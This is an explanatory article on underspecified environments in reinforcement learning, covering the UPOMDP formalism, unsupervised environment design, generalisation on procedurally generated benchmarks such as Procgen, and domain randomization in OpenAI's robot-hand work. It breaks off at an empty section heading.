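# Underspecified environments in reinforcement learning and why they matter for training general agents

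## What is an underspecified environment?

In reinforcement learning, an underspecified environment is one with free parameters, such as the layout of a maze, the friction of a floor or the goal of the task, which need values before an agent can act. Each complete set of values gives one ordinary environment, so a single underspecified environment stands for a whole family of them, without specifying how often each should be used in training. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term. One of its examples is a robot that must learn in simulation to pick objects out of a warehouse bin. A developer can easily say that the objects may lie anywhere in the bin, stacked or not, but would find it much harder to list every arrangement that matters and decide how often each should come up in training.

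### The agent and its environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. At every time step the environment is in some state, a full description of the situation. The agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the state, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, and training adjusts the policy to raise its return, the total reward over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less in this total. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

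A good running example is the grid maze from the 2020 paper, which has 13 by 13 tiles inside a border wall. The agent starts on one tile and must find a goal on another, with wall tiles in the way. It observes only a 5 by 5 patch of tiles and the direction it faces. It earns no reward until it reaches the goal, when it earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit). With a limit of 250 steps, an agent earns 0.82 if it arrives on step 50 and 0.1 if it arrives on the last step. Dennis and colleagues trained with a discount factor of γ = 0.995, which reduces the 0.82 to about 0.64 in the discounted return.

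The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. Dennis and colleagues write a POMDP as a tuple ⟨A, O, S, T, I, R, γ⟩:

- A, O and S are the sets of possible actions, observations and states.
- T is the transition function. Given a state and an action, it returns a probability for each possible next state.
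- I is the observation function, which turns a state into what the agent observes.
- R is the reward function, which attaches a number to each state.
- γ is the discount factor.

If the observations reveal the whole state, the model reduces to a plain Markov decision process (MDP). The maze observations do not, because two corridors in different corners can produce the same 5-by-5 view. A good policy therefore has to use past observations as well as the latest one, so Dennis and colleagues gave their maze agents a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next.

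### Adding the free parameters

An underspecified POMDP, or UPOMDP, adds the element Θ to the POMDP tuple, giving ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩. Θ is the set of settings that the designer leaves open, and the transition function now takes a setting θ from Θ as input, along with the state and action.

Suppose the maze agent tries to step forward from the centre tile. Whether it moves depends on whether the next tile is a wall, which is undetermined until the walls are placed. Once θ is fixed, T(s, a, θ) depends only on the state and action, and the environment becomes an ordinary POMDP, written M_θ. *CLUTR* (Azad, Gur and colleagues, 2022) writes this as "UPOMDP + θ = POMDP". Recent work, including *PACE* (2026), calls the resulting environment a level. Many papers also use "level" for θ itself, which is harmless because each θ determines one environment.

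Even a small maze has many possible levels. On a 3-by-3 grid, there are 9 places for the start, 8 left for the goal, and 7 remaining tiles that can each be wall or floor, which gives 9 × 8 × 2⁷ = 9,216 levels. The 13-by-13 maze has 169 places for the start, 168 for the goal, and up to 50 walls to place on the remaining 167 tiles. That gives about 6 × 10⁴⁷ levels, without counting the different directions the agent can face at the start. Some of these levels aren't useful because walls seal off the goal.

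The count also depends on how a level is encoded. If θ is a sequence of wall placements, as when a program builds the maze one tile at a time, the same 50 walls can appear in 50! (about 3 × 10⁶⁴) orders. Azad and colleagues treat this as a practical problem for any program that learns to build levels, and they avoid it by sorting the sequences. Under either count, an agent can train on only a tiny sample of the family, which is why researchers care which sample it gets.

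### What the designer can leave open

Almost any part of an environment can become a free parameter. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorted 55 families of environments by what varies within them. Most vary in more than one way, so the counts below overlap. The driving examples also come from the survey.

| What varies | In the maze | In driving | Environments, of 55 |
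|---|---|---|---|
| State at the start | Where the agent, goal and walls are | The location | 42 |
| Observations | The colours of the tiles | Weather and lighting | 29 |
| Reward | Which object the agent should reach | The destination | 20 |
| Dynamics | A slippery floor on which some moves fail | The road surface | 19 |

The counts are uneven because rearranging objects or changing their appearance is easy in most simulators, while varying the dynamics requires a physics engine with adjustable settings. None of the 55 varied the reward alone, which is difficult for a different reason. If the goal changes from level to level, the agent usually needs some indication of the current goal, or no single policy can do well on every level.

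The categories are partly a choice about how to describe the environment, and this choice doesn't change what the agent experiences. A wall can be part of the state, with one rule across all levels that walls block movement, or part of the dynamics, as a place where the action "forward" has no effect. The goal tile can be part of the state, with the single rule "reward for reaching the goal", or each level can have its own reward function.

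This explains why definitions of the UPOMDP differ from paper to paper without much consequence. In the 2020 version, only the transition function depends on θ. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, also let θ set the probabilities of the starting states, but keep one reward function for all levels. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, make both the transitions and the reward depend on θ. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) makes the transitions, the starting-state probabilities and the reward all depend on θ. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, take the reward out of the environment so that they can compare different goals on the same levels.

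Papers also differ over when θ may change. In the 2020 definition, it can take a new value at every time step, so a full setting is a sequence of values. In one experiment by Dennis and colleagues, for example, a second program applied extra torques to the joints of a simulated hopping robot at each step. Most later work holds θ fixed for an episode. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026), for instance, restates the 2020 tuple but has the parameters change from one environment to the next. The maze fits this simpler convention because its walls do not move.

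This matters less than one might expect, because a whole sequence of forces chosen in advance can be treated as one large θ for the episode. This fails only if whoever picks the forces can react to the agent's actions during the episode, since the agent then faces an opponent rather than a level. In the hopper experiment, the torques did not depend on the robot's state, so they can be treated as a single θ.

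### Agents that observe θ and agents that must infer it

The definition does not specify whether the agent observes θ. In the maze, observing θ would mean having a map. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume in their main analysis that the agent does observe it, so their policy takes both the level and the current state as inputs. Such an agent can in principle play the best policy for each level, because its input identifies the level. An agent that does not observe θ has to behave the same way in all the levels that fit its observations so far.

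That is often a modest handicap, because the maze agent can explore and rule out more layouts with each new view. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy with memory can adapt in this way within a single episode.

Sometimes exploration doesn't help, as in a simple example from Beukman and colleagues. Two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent, but the goal is in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and failing gives −1. An agent that observes θ knows which way to turn and gets 1 in both mazes. Without θ, the agent can always turn left, which gives 1 in the first maze and −1 in the second, or choose at random, which gives an average of 0 in each. More training can't make up the difference, because the agent has no way to find out which maze it is in.

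Giving an agent θ does not always help, and it is not always possible. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites an earlier comparison by Benjamins and colleagues, in which agents with direct access to the parameters did not always do better than agents that trained on the same kind of variety without it. How best to give an agent this information remained an open question. Kirk and colleagues also raise a practical objection for robots trained in simulation. A simulator can report the exact friction of its floor, but that value is not available on a real floor, so a policy that relies on it would be missing an input.

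### What the designer still decides

The designer of an underspecified environment still fixes a great deal. In the maze, the designer chose the size of the grid, the limit of 50 walls, the available actions, the reward formula and the 5-by-5 view. No choice of θ will produce a door, a moving obstacle or a maze with 60 walls. If the agent will need to deal with doors, the designer has to think of doors and add them to Θ.

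The designer writes the reward rule once, and it then applies to a huge number of levels that nobody will inspect. A rule that makes sense in the layouts the designer had in mind may make less sense in unusual ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward signal is reliable even in rare levels, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in those levels.

The way the designer encodes Θ also affects what agents can learn. Dennis and colleagues tried two encodings with a program that learned to build mazes. In the first, the program placed the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 walls. In the second, it went through all 169 tiles in order and placed the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing on each. The second encoding was more flexible because it didn't limit the number of walls, but the mazes that agents learned to solve with it had shortest paths of about 2 steps, compared with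 about 15 with the first. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained builder using the second encoding mostly produced impossible mazes, from which the agents could learn nothing. This was one comparison in one environment, but it suggests that two encodings of much the same family of environments can differ a lot in how useful they are for training.

### Level distributions, students and teachers

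Θ defines which levels are possible. Training also requires a level distribution, which assigns each level a probability of coming up. A policy's performance on a distribution is its expected return averaged over the levels, weighted by those probabilities, so the same policy can perform very differently under different distributions. For example, a policy that copes only with open floors will score well if most levels have few walls.

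The level distribution can stay the same throughout training or change. A curriculum is an arrangement of levels meant to make learning easier, typically from simple to hard. Liu and Chen define it as a network of levels, where an arrow from one level to another means that training on the first should help with the second. Such a curriculum could start with an empty maze and add one wall at each level. Other papers more often use the word for the changing level distribution itself, and a curriculum in this sense is adaptive if the changes depend on how well the agent is doing.

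Researchers usually describe this arrangement with two roles. The student is the agent in training. The teacher is whatever procedure chooses the student's levels, and it may be a neural network, a simple scoring rule or a random number generator. Training runs in a loop:

1. The teacher picks some levels from Θ.
2. The student plays them, and the training algorithm updates its policy.
3. The teacher picks again, possibly taking the student's new policy into account.

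Dennis and colleagues formalise the teacher as a function that takes the student's current policy and returns a distribution over levels. They call the problem of finding a good one unsupervised environment design (UED). *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes the same setup as a game in which the teacher maximises some measure of a level's usefulness. If that measure is constant, all levels are equally useful and the teacher draws them at random. This is domain randomization, the simplest method and the usual baseline.

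### Related models

Several other formalisms describe families of decision problems, and researchers switch between them freely. They differ mostly in whether they add a probability distribution over the family, a requirement to do well in the worst case, or neither.

The contextual MDP is the model most similar to the UPOMDP. Its "context" corresponds to θ and must stay constant within an episode. In Kirk and colleagues' definition, the context can affect the starting state, dynamics, observations and reward, and the agent may or may not observe it. Unlike a UPOMDP, a contextual MDP includes a distribution over contexts in its definition. Some authors use the name only when the agent observes the parameters. For example, Samvelyan (2024) says in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that adding θ to the observations turns a UPOMDP into a contextual MDP. In a hidden-parameter MDP, the parameter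 controls the dynamics, and the agent never observes it directly. A generalised version lets the parameter control the reward too.

Robust MDPs come from work on planning when the exact dynamics are unknown. The aim is to find a policy that does as well as possible under the worst dynamics in some set. Algorithms for these models tend to need mathematically convenient assumptions, which can fit environments like the maze badly. One common assumption is that the uncertainty is convex, meaning that any blend of two possible environments is also possible. An equal blend of "wall" and "floor" would be a tile that lets the agent through half the time, which no maze contains. Another is that the worst case can be chosen independently at each state, even if no single maze has all those features together.

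*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine et al., 2025) drops these assumptions. It studies a finite set of POMDPs that share states, actions and observations but may differ arbitrarily in everything else. For example, each POMDP could represent a different expert's view of how an endangered bird's population behaves. The paper describes underspecified POMDPs as equivalent to its model, which is true as long as Θ is finite. Bovy and colleagues compute policies by planning from a complete description of every environment, and maximise the reward in the worst one. UED researchers instead train neural networks by trial and error, and often minimise the worst-case regret, which is the shortfall from the best return achievable on a level.

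### Other meanings of "underspecified"

The same word has at least three other uses in AI research, and a search for it will turn up all of them.

The term "underspecified" is also applied to instructions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) deals with how a language-model agent can ask a useful question before it acts when a user's request leaves out something essential. The benchmark in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) has 69 families of tasks in DevOps, the work of deploying and running software. Within each family, the clarity of the instruction varies while the environment and the correct safe action stay the same. In an underspecified maze, by contrast, the task is always to reach the goal, and the surroundings vary.

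A reward is misspecified when the designer has written a complete rule that rewards the wrong thing. Leaving the positions of a maze's walls unspecified is not this kind of error, although an underspecified environment can also have a misspecified reward.

Finally, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) applies the term "underspecification" to whole machine-learning pipelines. In this sense, a pipeline is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the usual tests but behave differently in use. This is a defect that developers may not notice, whereas an underspecified environment has free parameters by design.

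## How does it differ from a fixed benchmark?

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing agents. Kirk and colleagues define it as an environment plus an evaluation protocol, which sets the training levels, the test levels and the amount of training allowed. An underspecified environment does not include the protocol. The same maze generator could therefore support benchmarks with one maze, 200 mazes, or a new maze in every episode, and a high score would mean something different in each.

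| The agent trains and is scored on | What a high score shows | What the agent could have memorised |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed environment | It does well in that environment | A sequence of actions, or a quirk of that environment |
| A fixed set of levels | It does well on those levels | A solution to each level |
| New levels from a generator | It does well on typical levels from that generator | Patterns that the generator's levels share |

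### What an agent can memorise

Researchers have long tested agents in the environment where they trained. The best-known example is the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games. Almost all of these games are deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) used an algorithm called the Brute to show that an agent can rely on determinism and memorisation, without a policy that can respond to surprises. It proposed "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This distinguishes the Brute from agents with more robust policies.

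Sticky actions make memorised sequences unreliable, but they leave other shortcuts open. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so an agent can infer the ball's height from that paddle. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested for such shortcuts by changing Atari games in ways that should make them no harder. One change stops the Pong opponent from moving while the ball travels towards the agent. All the agents had trained with sticky actions, yet even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 changed games. People who had practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes improved on 13 of the 15. Blüml and colleagues picked games where they already expected this contrast, so the result shows that such failures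 happen but not how common they are.

Adding a few more levels does not solve the problem. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a simple version of the game Zelda with five human-made levels. Agents that trained only on the first level averaged 6.97 out of 8 points on it, but scored between −0.58 and 0.07 on the other four, about as badly as random play. Agents that trained on four of the levels did well on all four, but scored only 1.91 on the fifth.

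Agents can memorise even when there is nothing general to learn. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) tested this by multiplying some of the rewards by random numbers. In a simulated throwing task, agents could still fit the training set perfectly but did worse on the test set.

### How many levels are enough?

With a generator, researchers can measure memorisation by varying the number of training levels and then testing on new ones. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues did this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin at the far right of the level, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, first released in 2018). The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin. A seed, the number that starts the generator's random choices, determines each level.

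The researchers trained agents on eight sets of levels, ranging in size from 100 to 16,000, and on an unlimited supply that provided about 2 million different levels. They trained every agent for 256 million steps and ran the experiment five times. They tried a small network with three convolutional layers, then a deeper one from the IMPALA system. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agents solved.

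| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent's generalisation gap is the difference between its average return on training levels and on test levels. Here, return is measured as the percentage of levels solved. With 100 training levels, the small network had a gap of about 33 percentage points. Cobbe and colleagues found substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and some even with 16,000. The training scores alone would have been misleading, because the agents with the highest training scores did worst on new levels.

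Even within this study, the number of levels needed varied with the network and the task. At 4,000 levels, the small network still had a gap of 12 points, while the deeper network had a gap of only 2. Mazes needed far more levels. The maze agent used the deeper network with a memory, and it saw a 9-by-9 patch at a time of random mazes that measured up to 25 by 25 cells. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 92% of them but only 68% of new ones. The gap was still about 6 points at 32,000 mazes and fell to about 1 point at 64,000.

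In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) extended the experiment to Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels that they first released in 2019. They trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on unseen ones.

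In many of the games, the training score also rose once the set of levels was large enough, even though a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the spread of easy and hard levels acts as a natural curriculum. They also picked one hard level in each of eight games and found that agents trained only on that level still earned no reward after 200 million steps.

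The Procgen team also tried a fixed sequence of levels. Each episode began on the same first level, and the agent moved to the next level whenever it succeeded, much as in an Atari game. Agents became competent on the first several levels in most games, but when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to other levels.

Later work suggests that 10,000 levels is not a general requirement. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) found that about 1,000 levels were enough in four tasks from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. They compared this with two Procgen games that needed more than 10,000, and attributed the difference to the greater variety of Procgen levels. The training methods also differed, so variety may not fully explain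 the difference. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) raised scores on new Procgen levels by changing the network to process several recent frames together. Larger versions scored higher still.

### When the gap is misleading

Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero, because it does equally badly everywhere. A small gap is therefore not always a good sign, and they recommend reporting it alongside the test score.

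Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, shows that a large gap can be ambiguous too. Keshari trained agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, and measured how well random play did on the same levels. The gaps in two of the games, Miner and Heist, were almost identical:

| Game | Generalisation gap | Agents' score on new levels | Random play on the same new levels |
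|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.55 | 5.93 | 1.17 |
| Heist | 1.54 | 2.88 | 3.15 |

The Miner agents had learned something that carried over to new levels, but the Heist agents did no better than chance there. In a 25-million-step run with more parallel copies of the game, the Heist agents' training score rose to 6.94, but their score on new levels was still only 3.00. These runs are short compared with the 200 million steps of the main Procgen experiments, so they don't show that Heist is beyond such agents. But the results show that, without a baseline for chance performance, training progress and a gap between training and new-level scores can't establish that anything has transferred.

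### What a fair test has to fix

A procedural benchmark such as Procgen is an underspecified environment with a fixed level distribution, where the seed corresponds to θ. On Procgen's easy setting, the usual protocol samples uniformly from the first 200 seeds for training and uses other seeds for testing. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still trains on levels 0 to 199 and tests from level 200 onwards. Using the same protocol helps researchers compare a new algorithm with older ones.

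An adaptive teacher can change the training distribution as the student improves, but every student has to be tested on the same fixed set of levels. If each teacher also chose the test levels, it could raise its student's score by choosing easy ones.

Even the choice of test levels within a fixed range can affect the result. Keshari compared two network designs on Heist, testing the same trained agents on three random draws of new levels. The p-value for the difference in their scores ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference was significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 depended on the draw. Keshari recommends fixing the seed for the draw and averaging over several draws. An average can still hide rare levels that an agent nearly always fails, so some evaluations also report results on the agent's worst levels.

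The rule for choosing actions also has to be the same. A policy usually assigns a probability to each action, and a tester can either sample an action from those probabilities or always take the most likely one. In Keshari's Miner experiment, sampling gave a score of 5.93 on new levels, while always taking the most likely action gave 0.60, which is worse than random play. Keshari found eleven published Procgen codebases that test agents on held-out levels, and nine of them did not set the rule explicitly in their test code.

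### New levels and new kinds of level

Held-out levels from the training generator give an in-distribution test. Such a test can reveal that an agent has memorised individual levels, but not how it would cope with levels that the generator rarely or never produces. Measuring that requires an out-of-distribution test. For an agent trained on 13-by-13 mazes with up to 50 walls, another such maze is an in-distribution test, and a much larger maze is an out-of-distribution test. *RLiD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of test for language models trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The models trained on 6-by-6 boards with one box, and were tested on 512 seeds for boards of that kind and 512 seeds for 8-by-8 boards with two boxes.

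Out-of-distribution tests vary in difficulty. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, an agent trains in environments where either friction or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. Setting both to 0.5 tests a new combination of familiar values, which is usually easier for the agent than setting friction to 0.2, a value outside the training range. Such tests are hard to set up with a generator that accepts only a seed, because researchers can't set friction or gravity directly. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend generators that randomise some details and let researchers control others.

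Justesen and colleagues showed how much an agent's success outside its training distribution can depend on the generator. They wrote level generators for four games, each with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1, and then tested the agents on human-made levels. The results for two of the games were very different:

- **Frogs**, a version of Frogger. Agents trained on gradually harder levels won 57% of their games on the hardest generated levels, but none on the five human-made levels. One human-made level had a river on the starting row, which the generator never produced. The other four were closer to some of the generated levels, and the researchers could not fully explain why the agents failed those too.
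- **Solarfox**, a game about collecting gems while dodging bullets. An agent trained on the hardest generated levels earned 63% of the maximum score on new levels of that kind, and between 45% and 76% on the human-made ones. This result comes from a single training run.

The researchers describe the risk as "overfitting on a higher level", to the generator's distribution instead of to particular levels. CoinRun's generator, for example, always puts the coin at the far right, so a high score on new levels can't show whether an agent is pursuing the coin or just heading right. Later researchers found agents that were just heading right.

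In *TAPE* (Pan, 2026), the agent sees a row of 32 black or white cells and tries to make them all one colour by flipping one cell per step. After each flip, a hidden rule updates every cell based on that cell and its two neighbours. Only this rule changes between training and testing, while the goal, observations and actions stay the same. All seven learning methods did worse on the new rules, with the best success rate falling from 8.2% to 5.6%. Part of the drop may come from harder test rules, since 22 of the 30 produce chaotic patterns. Even a planner that knew the true rule succeeded only 18.7% of the time with its limited search. A program that explicitly worked out which rule was in force did much better than the learning methods, but its success rate still fell from 27% on the training rules to 20% on the new ones.

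### When a fixed benchmark is the better choice

Fixed benchmarks take less compute to run. Training one agent on one Procgen game for 200 million steps took about 24 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) and 60 CPU-hours, and a study that varies the number of training levels repeats this for every training set. Cobbe and colleagues considered that impractical as a routine test and recommended a standard set of 500 training levels, or 200 on the easy setting, where training takes about 3 GPU-hours. A standard set also makes results from different laboratories easier to compare. Kirk and colleagues warn that small differences in protocol can favour one method over another.

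A single hard level is also useful for studying one difficulty in isolation. For instance, the eight hard Procgen levels test whether an agent can find a reward at all, without testing how well it generalises.

The drawback of a fixed test is that it can become less useful over time. Blüml and colleagues expect that agents may eventually overfit to their modified Atari games too, and fixed problem sets for language models lose their value once models solve nearly all the problems.

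A fixed environment is the right test when the agent will only work in that environment. A controller for one machine under unchanging conditions doesn't need to handle other machines, so memorising that one is fine. Training on more variety can even lower performance in such a case. In the CoinRun study, the small network solved 99.5% of its training levels when it trained on only 100, but 91% when it trained on an unbounded supply.

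## Why would variety make an agent more general?

There are three main arguments for training an agent on many levels if it will face new ones. Variety makes shortcuts fail. It also penalises the agent for acting as though it knew which level it was in, when hedging or looking around would be safer. And it can teach an agent with memory to adapt during an episode. These arguments depend on different conditions, so evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

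### Variety makes shortcuts fail

A shortcut is a rule that earns reward on some levels for reasons that don't hold on the rest. If every training maze has its goal in the top-right corner, an agent can ignore the walls it sees and learn to head for that corner. If the goal is equally likely to be on any of the 169 tiles, heading for the corner earns little reward, so training favours policies that look for the goal.

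*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formalises the effect of variety for networks that interpret images. An observation o(x, e) depends on a relevant property x, such as an object's pose, and an irrelevant property e, such as its texture. The two vary independently, and training minimises the average error over both. If the correct answer doesn't depend on e, this encourages the network to ignore e. Without independence, the network might not learn to do so. For example, if the red objects in training always lay on the left, colour would predict position, and the network could reduce its error by using colour.

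Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tested the idea on a real table. They trained a network to locate an object from a single camera image, using only crude simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and up to 10 other objects as distractors. On real photographs, its average error was about 1.5 cm. Two of their comparisons bear directly on shortcuts:

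- With 10,000 training images, accuracy got much worse when the images used fewer than 1,000 different textures.
- When the training images contained no distractors, the average error on cluttered real scenes was 7.2 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method.

A robot using the network's estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Only the object detector was learned, and standard motion-planning software moved the arm. The result is still often cited as an early success for transferring robot skills from simulation to reality.

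### An agent is uncertain even when it sees everything

The second argument applies even when the agent observes the full state. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that the agent may still not know how to interpret what it sees, because it has trained on only some of the levels.

Their first example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure, or peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. In new zoos, it may read the map correctly only 80% of the time, for example, which would make peeking the better strategy. Standard training doesn't teach the robot this, because peeking is the worse strategy in every training zoo.

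They tested a similar idea with pictures of clothing. The agent sees a picture and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0, while a wrong guess gives a reward of -1 and the agent tries again with the same picture. A standard algorithm, DQN, learned to give each picture one fixed label. This is ideal for pictures it knows, but when it misjudged a new picture, it repeated the same wrong answer until the episode ended.

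Suppose the agent's training leaves it 60% confident that a picture shows a shirt, 30% that it shows a coat and 10% that it shows a dress, and that these probabilities are accurate. With a limit of 20 guesses, the expected returns are:

| Strategy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 0.4 × −20 = −8 |
| Guess at random, with probabilities proportional to √0.6, √0.3 and √0.1 | About −1.7 |
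| Guess "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | 0.3 × −1 + 0.1 × −2 = −0.5 |

Elimination is the best strategy, but it requires the agent to remember its earlier guesses. Ghosh and colleagues show that an agent without memory does best by guessing at random, with the probability of each guess proportional to the square root of the agent's confidence in it.

Their general model is the epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge. It is built in three steps:

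1. Start with a probability distribution over possible environments, and update it on the evidence from the training levels. In the clothing example, each possible environment is a different rule for labelling pictures.
2. At the start of each episode, draw one environment M from the updated distribution and keep it fixed.
3. Let the agent observe the ordinary state s, but not M. The full state of the new problem is the pair (M, s), so the problem is partially observable even if the original one was not.

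If the starting distribution is right, a policy's expected return in this model equals its expected return at test time. The best policy usually needs memory, because what happens early in an episode is evidence about M. It may also choose actions that aren't the best in any of the possible environments, just as peeking isn't the best action in any one zoo. Making a policy more random isn't a reliable substitute. A good maze agent might act decisively in familiar mazes and explore only in strange ones, but a general bonus for randomness rewards it in both.

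Variety helps in two ways. Training on more levels leaves the agent with less to be uncertain about, and training on levels it can't tell apart makes hedging worthwhile. The second benefit disappears if the agent can memorise every level, because it is then never uncertain during training and has no need to hedge.

Ghosh and colleagues tried to make agents account for their uncertainty with a method called LEEP. It trains four policies on different random samples of the same 200 Procgen levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy keeps any action that at least one of the four favours. On new levels, it beat PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. An ensemble without the penalty helped less. Four policies only crudely represent an agent's uncertainty, but the result suggests that generalisation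 depends on how an agent handles uncertainty as well as on how many levels it has seen.

### Agents with memory can learn during an episode

An agent that can gather evidence may not have to hedge for long. Suppose a robot must cross a floor that is equally likely to be dry or icy, and the two look the same. Running earns 10 points on a dry floor and −10 on ice, for an average of 0. Walking earns 4 on either. Now suppose the robot can first take one careful step, which loses 1 point but reveals which floor it is on. It can then run if the floor is dry, earning 9 in total, or walk if it is icy, earning 3, for an average of 6.

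A robot trained only on dry floors would never learn to test whether a floor is slippery. Training on both dry and wet floors rewards it for testing the floor, remembering the result and acting on it. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. Training adjusts the network's weights slowly over many episodes, and the trained network then adapts within one episode by updating its memory while the weights stay fixed.

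*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) suggests that this happens when there are too many environments for the network to memorise a separate solution for each. The agent must also be unable to identify the level just by looking. If ice were always blue, the robot could choose correctly without testing the floor.

### The robot hand

OpenAI's experiments with a five-fingered robot hand, published in 2018 and 2019, tested these ideas on real hardware. The first paper, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn a block to a series of target orientations. In each episode, the researchers randomized properties such as masses (0.5 to 1.5 times the usual value) and friction (0.7 to 1.3 times). They also added sensor noise and effects that the simulator left out, such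 as delayed actions and slack in the motors.

They then ran each policy 10 times on the real hand and counted how many targets it reached in a row, up to 50:

| Training conditions | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 |
| No varied physics | 2 |
| No unmodelled effects | 2 |
| No randomizations | 0 |
| All randomizations, policy without memory | 3 to 3.5 |

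Ten trials is a small sample, and the fully randomized policy's results ranged from 1 to 50. The team also tested the memoryless policies on a different day from the others, which matters because the robot often broke and changed slightly with each repair. Still, the gap between 13 and 0 is large, and a second finding fits the result for memory. After 5 seconds of simulated play, it was possible to tell from the contents of the policy's memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. In a simulator with no randomizations, policies with and without memory did equally well, so memory seems to help mainly when the policy has something to find out about its environment.

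The 2019 project replaced hand-picked ranges with automatic domain randomization, an adaptive curriculum. Training starts in a single simulated environment. The algorithm repeatedly sets one parameter, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and measures how well the policy performs. It widens the range if performance is good enough and narrows it if performance is too poor.

On the block task, Akkaya and colleagues compared this method with their older hand-picked ranges, training each policy for about 14 days. Both policies reached a median of 50 in simulation. On the real hand, the policy trained with automatic ranges reached 11.5 and the one trained with hand-picked ranges reached 1. A longer and larger run with automatic ranges reached 42.

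The best policy for the Rubik's cube completed a hard sequence of 26 face rotations in 2 of 10 trials, and at least half of it in 6 of 10. Ordinary software computed which faces to turn, and the policy handled the physical manipulation. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the system never completed the full sequence.

The same project provides some of the clearest evidence of learning within an episode. In 10,000 simulated trials, the policy's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds. Some of this could be the hand finding a better grip, so the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through a trial without moving the cube. The flips slowed and then sped up again, which a better grip can't explain. When the researchers disabled a random finger joint instead,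 failures jumped and then gradually became less common.

### XLand, the Adaptive Agent and Kinetix

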